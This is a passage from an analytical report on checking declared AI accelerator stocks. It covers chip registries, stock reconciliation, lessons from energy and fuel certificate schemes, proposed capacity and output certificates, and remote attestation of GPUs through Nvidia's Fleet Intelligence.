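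Replacements can easily cause errors because the operator must record both the new chip's receipt and the old chip's retirement. If an operator replaces 3 per cent of 10,000 chips a year (an assumed rate) and never removes the dead ones from its books, it will overstate its stock by 900 chips after three years without anybody intending to deceive. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would make this mistake harder to commit, because it counts broken chips as working until an international body has certified their destruction. This rule stops people from stealing chips simply by reporting them broken, but it also makes the register overstate working capacity. A lender would need a separate column for dead chips awaiting destruction.

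### When three records disagree

The equation becomes more useful when the figures come from different parties. For example, a hypothetical new operator in Malaysia starts the year with no chips. Nvidia records the sale of 10,000 H100s to a server maker for this operator. Malaysian customs records 1,200 servers, which hold 9,600 chips at eight per server. On 31 December the operator declares 9,100 chips.

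The records leave two gaps, 400 chips between Nvidia and customs and 500 between customs and the operator. Each has several possible explanations.

| Gap | Possible explanation | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | The chips are still at the server maker or at sea | Server maker's stock list, shipping documents |
| 400 | They entered Malaysia as spare parts or under a false description | Prices and weights on customs entries |
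| 400 | The server maker sold them to somebody else | Server maker's sales records |
| 500 | Some servers hold fewer than eight chips | Packing lists |
| 500 | The chips are in unopened crates or a spare-parts store | A count of the storerooms |
| 500 | The operator sent them away for repair | Repairer's records |
| 500 | Somebody resold or stole them, or they are running in an undeclared hall | Inspection, or serial numbers that turn up elsewhere |

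Counting servers rather than chips could explain the whole second gap. If 125 of the 1,200 servers hold four chips instead of eight, customs overcounted by 500 chips when it assumed eight per server.

Suppose the packing lists rule that out. The auditor finds 240 chips in finished servers at the server maker's warehouse and another 160 in a shipment that cleared customs on 4 January, which explains the gap of 400. The repairer has 180 of the operator's chips, and 100 more are in a storeroom. That leaves 220 chips unaccounted for, and few innocent explanations remain.

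Matching serial numbers lets the auditor identify the 220 unaccounted-for chips, which totals alone cannot do. One of them may later turn up in a warranty claim from another country. Matching also reveals errors that cancel out in the totals. An operator that had lost 720 chips and bought 500 smuggled ones would show the same remainder of 220. Serial numbers would reveal the 720 missing chips and, if the auditor read the numbers on the machines themselves, 500 that belonged to somebody else or had no recorded owner.

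An employee may know where the 220 went. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs New AI Chip Notification Requirement, Whistleblower Program, Researchers Say* (2025) reports a proposal for BIS to pay informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalty, as the US financial regulator does. On a $10 million fine, the reward would be $1 million to $3 million, which would give a warehouse manager a strong incentive to report what they know.

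A declaration can also exceed the known supply. If the operator had declared 10,300 chips, at least 300 could not have come from Nvidia's shipments to it that year. It might have bought the extra chips from another operator, smuggled them in, or made them up. Reconciliation would show that at least one record was wrong or incomplete, but not which one.

### Plans that exceed the known supply

Real figures from China show the same problem on a larger scale. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that companies planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in data centres in western China. US officials estimated that the whole country had about 25,000 such chips, less than a quarter of the planned number.

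The gap of 90,000 does not show that the companies were lying, because the stock equation does not include chips that companies only plan to acquire. The companies may have hoped to smuggle in the rest or expected the export rules to change. They may also have inflated the plans to obtain land, electricity or official approval, and two companies could have been counting on the same chips.

The officials' estimate of 25,000 chips could also have been too low. According to The Straits Times, US officials now believe that the smuggling of Nvidia's products to China is worth billions of dollars. At the unit price in the Kezhan shipment, a chip in an eight-chip server costs about $33,000, so $2 billion would buy some 60,000. This comparison is rough because more expensive Blackwell racks and smugglers' mark-ups would reduce the number, and the trade continued after the earlier estimate, but 25,000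 still looks like a minimum.

The discrepancy is even larger for the Yangtze River Delta Project, which local media described as designed for as many as 800,000 servers. If each held eight H200s, which match the H100 in peak speed, the site would have 6.4 million chips, over a quarter of the lower estimate of the world's capacity in mid-2026. The loan filings list only a tiny fraction of that, but they cover only hardware pledged as collateral, and many of the planned servers may not be meant for AI. Neither the plan nor the filings can therefore serve as an inventory. An auditor can use a plan to predict future receipts, but should add chips to the stock only when they arrive.

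### Four designs for a registry

The proposals have different purposes, which explains most of the differences in what they would record.

| Proposal | Chips covered | What it records | Weakness its authors acknowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit (2023) | Specialised data-centre chips, with an exemption for individuals | The owner of each chip, resale and damage | Governments may be unable to locate chips already sold |
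| Convergence Analysis (2024) | High-end AI chips | Manufacture and transfers | Reporting between foreign companies needs wider US powers, and BIS lacks money |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025) | "High-performance" chips, defined by benchmark tests | Production, specifications and sales, then ownership and movement | Millions of portable chips a year, and countries with few inspectors |
| Scher and colleagues (2025) | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Location, type, quantity, identifiers and connections | Small clusters are hard to find |

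Shavit's directory would help inspectors check whether anyone has trained a forbidden AI model. They would draw a random sample of chips from it and examine how the owners had used them. An owner could keep chips out of the sample by not listing them, so the directory has to be complete. The inspections would also test whether its entries are accurate. An owner who reported losing many chips could expect an investigation.

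Convergence Analysis' *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy*, which Deric Cheng posted in April 2024, considers what the US government could do alone. The think tank expects registration at manufacture to need little overhead, because Nvidia and AMD had more than 95 per cent of the market and BIS would have to deal with only two or three companies. It is less hopeful about tracking later sales. To make two foreign companies report a sale to each other, the United States would have to expand its Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US controls to some goods made abroad with American technology. The think tank expects allies to object to such a "drastic expansion".

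The argument for tracking only two or three companies is now weak. It relied on other designers keeping their chips and selling only cloud access, but those chips still count as capacity. A registry based on sales by Nvidia and AMD would miss Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, which now ship in large numbers. Registering chips at the foundry would include them, regardless of who uses them.

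*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a registry that starts from production. Chip makers, factories and suppliers would report their output and sales to an international body. Its inspectors would compare these reports with factory logs, customs papers and large cloud companies' purchase and deployment records, partly through surprise audits. A second system would track each finished chip by a cryptographic identifier. Al Ramiah and colleagues warn that this chain of custody could become merely symbolic without routine checks, and that poorer countries may need outside money for them. They leave the definition of a high-performance chip to a working group of governments, which would have to agree on it before anyone could file an entry.

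The register proposed by Scher and colleagues comes closest to checking an operator's declared capacity, because it covers holders' entire stocks. It is part of an agreement meant to stop the development of artificial superintelligence, and they accept that the political will for that agreement does not exist. The register's rules would work just as well without that aim. Each country would have 120 days to find its covered clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a list with serial numbers where available. It would update the list at least every 90 days. Anyone moving chips would need approval and have to give 14 days' notice so that inspectors could watch. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger data centre and use them remotely.

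The threshold of 16 H100-equivalents applies to memory as well as computing power. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total. Ten H200s, with 141 gigabytes each, have 1,410 gigabytes and so exceed the threshold, even though their computing power is only ten H100-equivalents. An operator that counted only computing power would wrongly leave them out.

### Old chips, foreign makers and small holders

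A registry that started in 2027 would begin with millions of chips already in use, compared with the hundreds of thousands that Shavit wrote of in 2023. The opening stock of these chips would be whatever their holders declared, and a false figure would stay in the equation indefinitely. If an operator with 5,000 chips declares 4,000 and then buys 2,000 more, it will report 6,000 when it has 7,000. The receipts will still match the maker's records, and the equation will still balance.

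Shavit expects older chips to matter less as newer ones surpass them, but Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. Both are right. If the world's stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, the chips that predate the registry will make up about 15 per cent of it after two years, but nearly all of them will still exist, and an operator could have 1,000 of them in a back room. Makers could reduce the problem by handing over their old sales and warranty records with serial numbers, which would at least identify each chip's first buyer.

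Makers outside the scheme cause a similar gap. China has a growing chip industry, and a US registry would receive no production figures from it. If an operator declared 5,000 Chinese accelerators, the auditor could count them on site but would have no maker's record to compare with the count. Scher and colleagues would deal with this by bringing China into the agreement from the start and halting production at factories that inspectors cannot monitor. A national registry has no such power, so its operators could conceal capacity by using foreign models whose numbers nobody can check.

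Small holders are the easiest to exempt, though exempting them has a drawback. Suppose registration takes 40 hours a year at $50 an hour, or $2,000. For the owner of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, that is 0.4 per cent of the hardware's value every year. An operator with 10,000 chips could spend $100,000 a year on registration, and that would be only about 0.03 per cent of its hardware's value. Scher and colleagues set their threshold at 16 partly because few individuals own that many chips, and partly because smaller clusters are increasingly hard to find. They think sites with 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100.

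An owner of exactly 16 H100s would not have to register. A thousand such owners could hold 16,000 unregistered chips, more than the entire fleet in the reconciliation example. The draft forbids splitting up a cluster to escape the rule and calls for "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales. To enforce the ban, somebody would have to notice that the same people controlled a thousand small buyers, so the maker's sales records would have to name the people who control each buyer.

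## Certificates for capacity and for output, and the record of energy certificates

A lender can use a registry to find out who holds a chip, but must still decide whether to believe the operator's total. In a certificate scheme, an authority or auditor checks the total and issues numbered units for the amount it accepts. Later buyers of those units rely on that check. Energy regulators have run such schemes for decades. No government, company or exchange appears to issue certificates for accelerator capacity or for the hours that accelerators deliver, so a scheme for computing would have to base its design on those for electricity and fuel.

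### From accreditation to retirement

Australia's Renewable Energy Target obliges companies that buy electricity wholesale, mostly retailers, to surrender certificates every year. In 2025 they owed certificates from large plants for 17.91 per cent of the electricity they bought, so a retailer that bought 1 million megawatt-hours owed 179,100 certificates. The Clean Energy Regulator, the government agency that runs the scheme, approved 409 large power stations in 2025, according to its *Renewable Energy Target Administrative Report 2025* (2026). An approved wind farm receives one certificate for each megawatt-hour of eligible electricity it generates and can sell the certificates to a retailer or a dealer. When a retailer surrenders them, the regulator retires them so that nobody can use them again.

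The regulator's figures for the 2025 obligations, in millions of certificates, add up like this:

15.9 carried over + 59.7 issued − 32.0 surrendered by retailers − 15.3 surrendered for other purposes − 3.4 used to reclaim penalties = 24.9

The regulator puts the remainder at 24.8 million because it rounds later. Most of the 15.3 million came from companies supporting claims that they use renewable power. The calculation applies the stock equation to certificates instead of chips. It shows that no certificate went missing, but the evidence that the electricity was generated is only as reliable as the meter readings.

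The scheme also needs a rule that nobody may issue two units for the same megawatt-hour, gallon or chip. Under the US Renewable Fuel Standard, refiners and importers of petrol and diesel must obtain credits for renewable fuel. The Environmental Protection Agency, which runs the programme, alleged that some fuel connected with NGL Crude Logistics had earned credits twice. In a 2018 settlement, NGL agreed to pay $25 million and retire 36 million credits, which took valid credits off the market to make up for the false ones.

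Unique numbers should make such duplicates easy to spot if they are copied correctly, but people often make mistakes with long numbers. The EPA at first gave every fuel credit a 38-digit code. Companies found the codes confusing, and mistakes in them produced invalid credits, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *The EPA Must Improve Controls and Integrate Its Information System* (2023). The agency replaced the codes with a database that moves credits between accounts once buyer and seller have entered matching records. A scheme for accelerators would have similar errors if technicians typed chip numbers by hand.

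### Deeming and metering in Australia

Small systems in Australia earn certificates for being there, and large ones for the electricity they generate, a distinction that the Australian Government's *Explanatory Statement* (2025) traces to the Renewable Energy (Electricity) Act. Crediting a small system with an assumed output is called deeming. Solar panels on a roof typically receive all their certificates at installation, by a formula that GSES's *STC vs LGC* (2026), an engineering firm's calculator, sets out:

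certificates = rated kilowatts × zone rating × years deemed

The zone rating is the number of megawatt-hours a year that the scheme assumes each kilowatt of panels will generate in that part of the country. The Clean Energy Regulator counts five years of this assumed output for a system installed in 2026. A common household system of 6.6 kilowatts in a zone rated 1.382 gets 6.6 × 1.382 × 5 = 45.6, rounded down to 45 certificates. At the end-2025 price of A$39.85 each, they would be worth about A$1,790.

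The deeming period shortens by a year each year because the scheme closes at the end of 2030, not because the panels wear out. They will probably keep working long after the last deemed year. The same system installed in 2030 would get nine certificates. A system installed on 31 December 2026 also gets five years' worth of certificates, although only four years of the scheme remain.

Deeming can be accurate on average but wrong for almost every individual roof. If trees shade the panels and they produce 7 megawatt-hours a year, five years of metering would yield 35 certificates, but deeming yields 45. If the owner never switches the panels on, metering would yield none, but deeming would still yield 45. The regulator accepts these errors partly because Australians installed around 269,000 small solar systems in 2025, and checking each one once at installation is much cheaper than reading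 its meter for years. Another reason is that the household gets the money when it has to pay for the panels.

The drawback of deeming is that owners gain more by overstating a system's size. The Australian government has proposed extending deeming to systems between 100 kilowatts and 1 megawatt, with five years deemed for every installation up to 2030. A 500-kilowatt system in the same zone would get 3,455 certificates on installation, worth about A$137,700 at the small-system price. With metering, it would earn 691 certificates a year, worth A$4,300 at the end-2025 price of A$6.25 for large-plant certificates. An owner who overstated the system's size by 10 per cent would gain about A$13,800 under deeming but nothing under metering, because metered certificates depend on the electricity actually generated.

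Home battery certificates are the closest in the scheme to certificates for pure capacity, since they depend on usable kilowatt-hours of storage. Home batteries became eligible in July 2025, and their average size grew from 19.5 kilowatt-hours in the third quarter to 26.8 in the fourth. The programme's estimated cost rose from A$2.3 billion to A$7.2 billion, according to *More than 60 percent of home battery installations inspected in Australia* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026). Since May 2026, batteries between 14 and 28 kilowatt-hours have received 40 per cent fewer certificates than smaller ones, and those above 28 have received 85 per cent fewer. Households may have wanted large batteries anyway, but the original flat rate probably encouraged them. A subsidy per installed accelerator would give operators a similar reason to buy chips they don't need or keep obsolete ones plugged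 in.

### Inspections and serial numbers

The Clean Energy Regulator must inspect a statistically significant sample of small systems each year. *Small-scale renewable energy system inspections*, published by the regulator, explains that contractors independent of the installer carry out the inspections and need the owner's written consent. The solar results below come from the regulator's *Inspections update No. 24*, which covers the year to June 2025, and the battery results come from UTS.

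| Systems inspected | Number | Substandard | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar installed in 2024, random sample | 1,197 | 18.6% | 0.4% |
| Solar from installers with earlier bad results | 17 | 41% | 6% |
| Home batteries, July 2025 to April 2026 | 1,278 | 60.8% | 1.2% |

Inspectors mostly marked solar systems down for poor wiring, mounting and earthing, and UTS attributes the battery failures to how the batteries were installed rather than to the batteries themselves, so 18.6 per cent is not the share of false certificates. The proportion of certificates issued for panels that don't exist could be far lower. The ratings would not show it, because they have no category for missing panels and someone who claimed for them is unlikely to invite an inspector in.

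Some false statements leave no trace in the hardware. The rules require the listed installer to be present. After an allegation that this had not happened, the regulator inspected seven systems and found that all were safe and met the standards. In another case, the retailer RACV Solar submitted false statements that a particular accredited person had installed or supervised 28 systems, according to a regulator's statement quoted in PV Tech's *Australia*. Detecting such false statements takes work records and interviews. Likewise, an inspector can count 1,000 accelerators in a hall without learning who owns them.

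The Clean Energy Regulator relies on serial numbers to check the hardware itself. Installers scan each solar panel with a phone app, which checks the number against a database supplied by the manufacturer and returns a result within seconds, according to the regulator. The regulator then built its own ledger, meant to hold the serial number of every eligible panel supplied to the Australian market, so that it could compare those numbers with the ones in certificate claims. Manufacturers that supply no data risk losing their place on the list of approved panels, according to the regulator's *Solar panel serial number ledger goes live*.

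This check should catch an invented serial number, or a real one claimed by two installers. It can't catch an installer who scans real panels in a warehouse and never installs them. The manufacturer's data can also be wrong. In May 2020 Trina Solar, a large panel maker, gave the regulator a legally enforceable undertaking after anomalies turned up in the serial numbers it had supplied, according to the Clean Energy Regulator's *Standard STC processing resumes Trina Solar panels*. An accelerator scheme that accepted Nvidia's list without question would have the same weakness.

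The Clean Energy Regulator's main sanction is exclusion, and an installer that depends on certificates for its sales has a lot to lose from it. In the three months to June 2026, the regulator suspended 21 companies from the small-scale scheme for failing its test of fitness and integrity (Clean Energy Regulator, 2026).

### Credits for fuel that nobody made

The American fuel credits show what happens when the authority relies on the producer's own report of quantity. A producer of renewable fuel enters its output in the EPA's database and receives between 1 and 1.7 credits a gallon, depending on the fuel. The credits stay with the fuel until a blender mixes it into ordinary petrol or diesel, and then trade separately. A refinery with no blending business can meet its obligation by buying and retiring separated credits, so it may never handle the fuel they represent.

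In 2011 and 2012 investigators found producers who had sold credits for biodiesel they had not made. Prosecutors charged Rodney Hailey, the owner of Clean Green Fuel in Maryland, with selling more than 32 million fraudulent credits, according to JD Supra's *EPA Issues Notices of Violation*. Two other companies, Absolute Fuels and Green Diesel, did much the same on a larger scale. The usual total for the three is 140 million credits. NATSO, a trade association of truck stops, attributes that figure to the EPA in *EPA Discovers More RIN Fraud*. The American Energy Alliance, an advocacy group that opposes the fuel mandate, gives "more than 140 million" in *The Latest Case of Ethanol Fraud*. Even at 1.7 credits a gallon, 140 million credits represent at least 82 million gallons of biodiesel that was never made.

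Buyers lost more than the money they had paid for the credits. Under the EPA's "buyer beware" policy, a company that used a false credit had broken the law even if it had acted in good faith, and had to buy a valid credit to replace it. The agency sent 24 violation notices to companies that had used Hailey's credits, according to the EPA's *Clean Green Fuels, LLC Notice of Violations*. NATSO reported that the agency later fined 30 companies that had bought credits from Hailey or Absolute Fuels, with fines ranging from less than $500 to $350,000.

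By 2023 the inspector general had counted nearly 339 million fraudulent credits from 13 companies, which had collected about $87 million. Sixty-eight buyers had purchased 164 million of the credits and paid $8.1 million in civil penalties, or about 5 cents a credit. A refiner that bought a million false credits at 50 cents each would have lost $500,000 on the purchase and spent a similar amount on replacements, but at the average rate it would have paid only about $50,000 in penalties.

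Some refiners began to buy only from producers they already trusted, and a few did their own audits. Small biodiesel plants then had trouble selling genuine credits, because few refiners would pay to audit a small plant.

### How the voluntary audit changed the checks

The EPA responded with a voluntary programme, described in its *RFS Renewable Identification Number (RIN) Quality Assurance Program* (2014). A producer can hire an independent auditor, who follows an EPA-approved plan. The auditor visits the plant, checks the raw materials, compares them with the fuel produced, and then compares the fuel with the credits. Hailey's business would have failed the first comparison, because producing enough biodiesel for 32 million credits takes a great deal of vegetable oil or fat.

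A buyer of an audited credit that turns out to be false has a defence against civil penalties if the buyer did not know or have reason to know of the fault, did not cause it, and had no financial interest in the producer. The EPA must also be notified within five business days of the problem's discovery, and a buyer that has used the credit must correct its records. The defence covers only the penalty, so if the producer does not replace the false credit, the refiner that used it still has to, apart from a limited exemption for 2014 to 2016.

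The EPA had also tried a stricter version, in which auditors monitored plants continuously and replaced false credits themselves if the producer did not. It capped each auditor's liability at 2 per cent of the credits that auditor had verified in the current year and the previous four. Auditors had to hold money or credits in reserve to cover this liability, and many found that too expensive. Four auditors pre-registered plans for the stricter version, but only one used it. By February 2014, it accounted for less than a fifth of the nearly 480 million credits that auditors had checked or were checking. The EPA dropped the stricter version for credits generated after 2014.

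An early failure of the programme was arguably worse than having no audit. Genscape, one of the approved auditors, verified more than 71 million fraudulent credits, which reportedly sold for $57 million. Its own auditor had found evidence of the fraud, but the company accepted assurances from one producer's president. In 2019 the EPA cancelled Genscape's registration and required it to replace the false credits. Genscape appealed, and in a 2022 settlement agreed to buy and retire 24 million credits, about a third of the number it had wrongly approved.

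Producers pay their auditors, and the EPA also let auditors sell them other services, so an auditor could end up checking its own work. A lawyer in the EPA's enforcement office told the inspector general's team that this made the programme, as it then stood, ineffective. That may be too harsh, because one bad auditor in the first years does not show that the others missed much. But the case does show that an independence requirement is weak if the auditor's income depends on the company it audits.

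The inspector general's staff also tested the database by registering an imaginary plant with a production capacity of zero and creating 1,000 credits for it, which the system accepted. The EPA had producers' capacity figures but did not compare them with the credits they claimed. It agreed to start identifying such cases by March 2024. Limited funding may partly explain the missing check. The office that ran the programme spent about $3.8 million a year on it, while the credits traded in 2022 were worth some $38 billion.

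### Two certificates for accelerators

An accelerator scheme would need separate certificates for what an operator has and for what the machines do.

A capacity certificate could stand for one H100-equivalent of working accelerators, with known chip numbers, at a named site throughout a stated quarter. An operator with 1,000 H100s would get 1,000 certificates, which would expire when the quarter ended. Without an expiry date, a certificate would outlast its chip, and a lender could be holding one for a machine scrapped two years earlier.

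An output certificate could stand for one delivered accelerator-hour, meaning an hour in which a known chip of a stated model ran real work at or above a stated speed. The scheme would need a rule for hours when a customer pays for a chip but leaves it idle. The operator will want certificates for those hours because it supplied the chip, but counting them would overstate how much computing took place. Certifying them separately as "available hours" would avoid the dispute.

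| | Capacity certificate | Output certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One H100-equivalent, installed and working for a quarter | One hour of work by one chip of a stated model |
| Evidence for issue | Maker's and owner's records, chip identities, a count or sample on site, a short performance test | Usage logs tied to chip identities, customers' invoices, electricity readings, performance measurements |
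| Nearest energy scheme | Australian home batteries | Australian large power stations |
| Likely false claim | Absent, dead or weaker chips | Idle hours, invented jobs, hours sold twice |
| First party liable | Operator | Operator |

Output certificates need much more data, so an authority might be tempted to deem the output:

deemed hours = working chips × hours in the period × assumed share of time in use

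At an assumed utilisation of 60 per cent, 1,000 chips would earn 438,000 certificates in a month of 730 hours. If customers used the chips only 45 per cent of the time, the operator would deliver 328,500 chip-hours, and a quarter of the certificates would correspond to no delivered computing. The error could be much larger than for solar panels, because neighbouring roofs get similar sunlight, while one data centre may be full and the next half empty. Deeming is therefore a poor way to certify delivered computing, except perhaps for operators too small to justify the cost of measurement.

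Even a metered scheme should compare claimed output with capacity. A thousand chips can deliver at most 730,000 accelerator-hours in a 730-hour month, so software could immediately reject a claim for 800,000. The EPA's database lacked this check.

### Who pays for a false certificate

The operator should be liable first, because it controls the machines and knows before anyone else when they fail or leave the building. The auditor should also be liable if it certified chips it had not checked, or ignored evidence as Genscape did. It is less clear how much liability auditors could bear. Under the EPA's 2 per cent cap, an auditor that had certified 100,000 H100s would be liable for up to 2,000 of them, or $50 million at $25,000 each. It would need insurance and would pass on the cost in its fees, which drove fuel producers away from the strict audit.

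Replacing invalid certificates works less well for chips than for fuel. Valid fuel credits are interchangeable, so a refiner can buy more to replace invalid ones. A lender whose collateral is missing gains nothing from a certificate for chips in somebody else's data centre, and needs money or other chips that it can seize. Output is easier to replace because the operator can deliver the missing hours later, although that may not help a customer who needed the results earlier.

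For the same reason, capacity certificates should stay tied to the chips, unlike biofuel credits, which can be separated from the fuel. Separation lets a refinery support biofuel production a thousand miles away, which suits a national quota. A buyer of detached capacity certificates would know only that some operator has accelerators, not which operator or where. Operators could transfer output certificates more freely, for instance to companies that resell their computing time.

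### One chip and five claims

A chip's owner, host, operator and tenant can all claim it, as can a bank that holds it as security. If the scheme lets all five apply, it could issue 5,000 capacity certificates for 1,000 H100s. The simplest remedy is to let only the operator apply and to record the other parties' interests on the same certificate.

| Party | What it can truthfully say | Entry on the certificate |
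|---|---|---|
| Finance company | "We own 1,000 H100s" | Owner |
| Landlord | "Our building contains 1,000 H100s" | Site |
| Neocloud | "We run 1,000 H100s" | Holder |
| AI developer | "We have the use of 1,000 H100s" | Tenant, with the dates of the lease |
| Bank | "1,000 H100s secure our loan" | Lender, with the date of the pledge |

The lender's entry would show if an owner had pledged the same chips to two banks, borrowing against $50 million of collateral while owning only $25 million. The tenant's entry would show if an operator had promised 600 of the chips to each of two customers.

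Hours can also be double-counted. If the AI developer resells its computing time, both it and the neocloud might report the same 600,000 hours for a month. The error would be detectable because the total of 1.2 million exceeds the 730,000 hours that the chips could deliver. But if both reported the same 300,000 hours, the total of 600,000 would look plausible. Only the operator should therefore receive certificates for hours, and a reseller should pass on the ones it has bought.

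Chips that move during a quarter could earn certificates at both sites unless the scheme divides the quarter between the sites. Double counting is harder to prevent when chips are registered in two schemes. Australia started a second certificate scheme for renewable electricity in November 2025, to run alongside the old one until 2030, but one regulator administers both. Two countries that each certified accelerators would have no common administrator, so they would have to compare chip identification numbers to find an operator that had registered the same chips in both.

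### GPU futures and loans against chips

The most standardised claim on computing so far is a futures contract from CME Group, which runs large derivatives exchanges in the United States. *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) describes one contract for the H100 and another for the B200, a Blackwell chip. Each covers 730 GPU-hours, equal to renting one chip for a month, and follows an index of hourly rental prices from the data company Silicon Data (CME Group, 2026).

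Suppose a company expects to rent 100 H100s in March and buys 100 March contracts at $2.00 an hour. If the contracts settle at $2.50, it receives 100 × 730 hours × $0.50 = $36,500, which makes up for the higher rent. The contracts are settled in cash, and nobody delivers any computing. The seller doesn't need to own any accelerators, so the number of outstanding contracts is not evidence of how many accelerators exist.

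CME planned to open trading in compute futures on 5 October 2026, but Campbell reported shortly beforehand, in *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*, that it would not have approval from the US derivatives regulator by then. The rival exchanges ICE and Architect were also preparing contracts, according to finanzen.at's *CME startet Compute-Futures* (2026). If these markets succeed, a certificate scheme could adopt their unit and use their prices to calculate compensation for missing hours. A contract that required the seller to deliver the hours would be closer to an output certificate, because a seller without machines would have to find some or default.

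Loans secured on chips come closer to a capacity certificate, since they concern particular machines. The Shanghai bank loan that Bloomberg's reporters traced listed a rack with its serial number. But a loan document records what the borrower has pledged, and its accuracy depends on how carefully the lender checked. Public registers of such loans don't solve this problem. In the United States, a lender protects its claim on equipment by filing a notice, and the filing office does not check that the equipment exists. A digital token representing a share in a GPU would have the same limitation, because a blockchain can show who owns the token but not whether the chip exists. A lender that wanted stronger evidence could make each loan payment depend on a fresh capacity certificate from an auditor it had chosen and paid.

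## Device certificates and remote attestation of installed chips

Besides a serial number, each newer accelerator has a secret key that it can use to prove over a network which chip it is. This is called remote attestation. An auditor sends the chip an unpredictable challenge, and the chip returns an answer signed with its key. Attestation gives lenders and regulators much better evidence of a declared chip's existence than paperwork does, but it works only for chips that the operator has declared and switched on.

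### How a chip answers a challenge

Attestation relies on digital signatures. Each chip has two matching keys, a private one that never leaves it and a public one that anybody may see. The private key turns a message into a signature. The public key shows whether the matching private key made that signature, and whether anybody has since changed the message:

signature = Sign(private key, message)

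Verify(public key, message, signature) = yes or no

The process has five steps:

1. At manufacture, the maker gives the chip a unique private key, or a secret from which the chip derives one. It also issues a device certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip with a particular identity.
2. The auditor obtains this certificate and the ones above it. Typically the maker's master key, called the root, signs certificates for a few intermediate keys, and those keys sign the certificates of individual chips. An auditor who has the root's public key can check every link in this chain.
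3. The auditor sends the chip a nonce, a long random number used only once.
4. The chip calculates fingerprints of its firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls it, and signs them together with the nonce.
5. The auditor checks the certificates, the signature and the nonce, then compares the fingerprints with the maker's reference values for approved firmware.

The nonce prevents an operator from reusing old answers. Suppose a chip answers a challenge on 1 March and the operator sells the chip the next day. The operator may still have the signed answer, but it contains the nonce from 1 March, so it will fail the check on 1 April, which uses a new nonce.

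A chip can pass the signature check but fail the firmware check, perhaps because its firmware is out of date. The chip still exists and belongs in the count. An auditor should record the two results separately and investigate the failure, because altered firmware could misreport other things about the chip.

### What a valid reply proves

A valid reply proves that a genuine chip with a known identity answered after the auditor sent the challenge. The auditor can therefore use it to detect some false declarations, but not all.

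| False declaration | Does attestation expose it? |
|---|---|
| The chips do not exist | Yes, since no key can sign for them |
| The chips are dead | Usually, though a damaged chip may still be able to sign |
| H20s declared as H100s | Yes, if the maker's records link each identity to a model |
| The chips belong to another operator | No, unless the auditor also has ownership records |
| The chips are in another country | No |
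| The operator has more chips than it declared | No, since nobody challenges the others |

The number of distinct valid replies sets a minimum for the number of working chips the operator can reach. If an operator with 1,000 H100s tells its bank it has 1,200 and the bank requests a reply from each, at least 200 valid replies will be missing unless the operator borrows chips. If the same operator tells the licensing authority it has 750, the authority will receive all 750 replies it requests and won't detect the other 250 chips. Attestation is therefore much more useful to a lender than to an authority enforcing a limit.

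Remote attestation is particularly good at detecting fake hardware. US prosecutors have accused people associated with the server maker Supermicro of helping to divert about $2.5 billion of servers to China, using false paperwork and dummy server shells, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. A shell may fool a visitor who counts servers, but it can't answer an attestation challenge because it has no key.

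### What Fleet Intelligence collects

Nvidia offers attestation as part of Fleet Intelligence, a service for monitoring chips in data centres. The operator installs a program called an agent on each server. The agent sends readings of power use, temperature, utilisation and errors to Nvidia's cloud service, which shows them to the operator on a dashboard. The agent does not change the system, according to Nvidia's *fleet-intelligence-agent* (2026), which accompanies the program's public source code.

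For attestation, the agent collects signed evidence from each GPU and passes it to a second Nvidia service. That service compares the evidence with reference values that Nvidia produces when it builds the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail.

By default, the agent sends health data every minute, takes an inventory every hour and runs attestation every 24 hours, according to Nvidia's *Configuration* guide. Operators can shorten the attestation interval to five minutes or turn attestation off. They can also withdraw a server from the service with one command, according to Nvidia's *Usage* guide. These options make sense in a tool that operators use for their own purposes, but an auditor relying on it would have to treat any chip that was not reporting as missing until the operator explained why.

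The service monitors more generations of chips than it can attest:

| Generation | Examples | Monitoring | Attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere | A100 | Yes | No |
| Ada Lovelace | L40, L40S | Yes | No |
| Hopper | H100, H200 | Yes | No |
| Blackwell | B200, GB300 | Yes | Yes |
| Vera Rubin | Successor to Blackwell | Yes | Yes |

According to the release notes in Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence*, Nvidia added the two oldest generations in version 1.4, after the general release. The service's lack of attestation for Hopper is a bigger gap, because Hoppers made up 57 per cent of the 7 million Hopper chips and Blackwell packages sold by October 2025, going by Huang's sales figures.

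The H100 has a key suitable for attestation. Intel (2026) lists it among the chips that Intel's attestation service can check when they run in confidential-computing mode, which protects a customer's data during processing. Fleet Intelligence attests chips outside that mode, but only those from Blackwell and newer generations, according to Nvidia's *RPM Installation* guide. An auditor could therefore check some H100s through Intel's service, but only if the operator ran them in confidential-computing mode.

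Operators can also download an inventory report with Nvidia's digital signature and give it to an auditor. According to Nvidia's *Reports* guide, the auditor can verify that Nvidia's service produced the file and that nobody has altered it since. The signature does not prove that the inventory is complete, because the operator can restrict the report to certain sites, groups of servers or dates before downloading it. An operator with 10,000 chips could obtain a validly signed report that covers only 7,000 of them. An auditor would need to know which filters the operator used, and even then could not see servers that do not run the agent.

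The inventory can also contain ordinary mistakes. Nvidia fixed a bug that gave duplicate serial numbers for GB200s, a Blackwell product. A count of distinct serial numbers would have been too low, and a comparison with sales records would have suggested that chips were missing. Auditors should count identities from device certificates where they can, and use the serial numbers in the inventory to find the machines.

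### From optional tool to condition of supply

Nvidia announced its GPU monitoring software in December 2025 as an optional service that customers would install themselves. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, thought it unlikely to do much against smuggling because operators could decline to use it. Nvidia made the service generally available, free of charge, on 11 May 2026 and presented it mainly as a way to find faults and idle chips (Nvidia, 2026).

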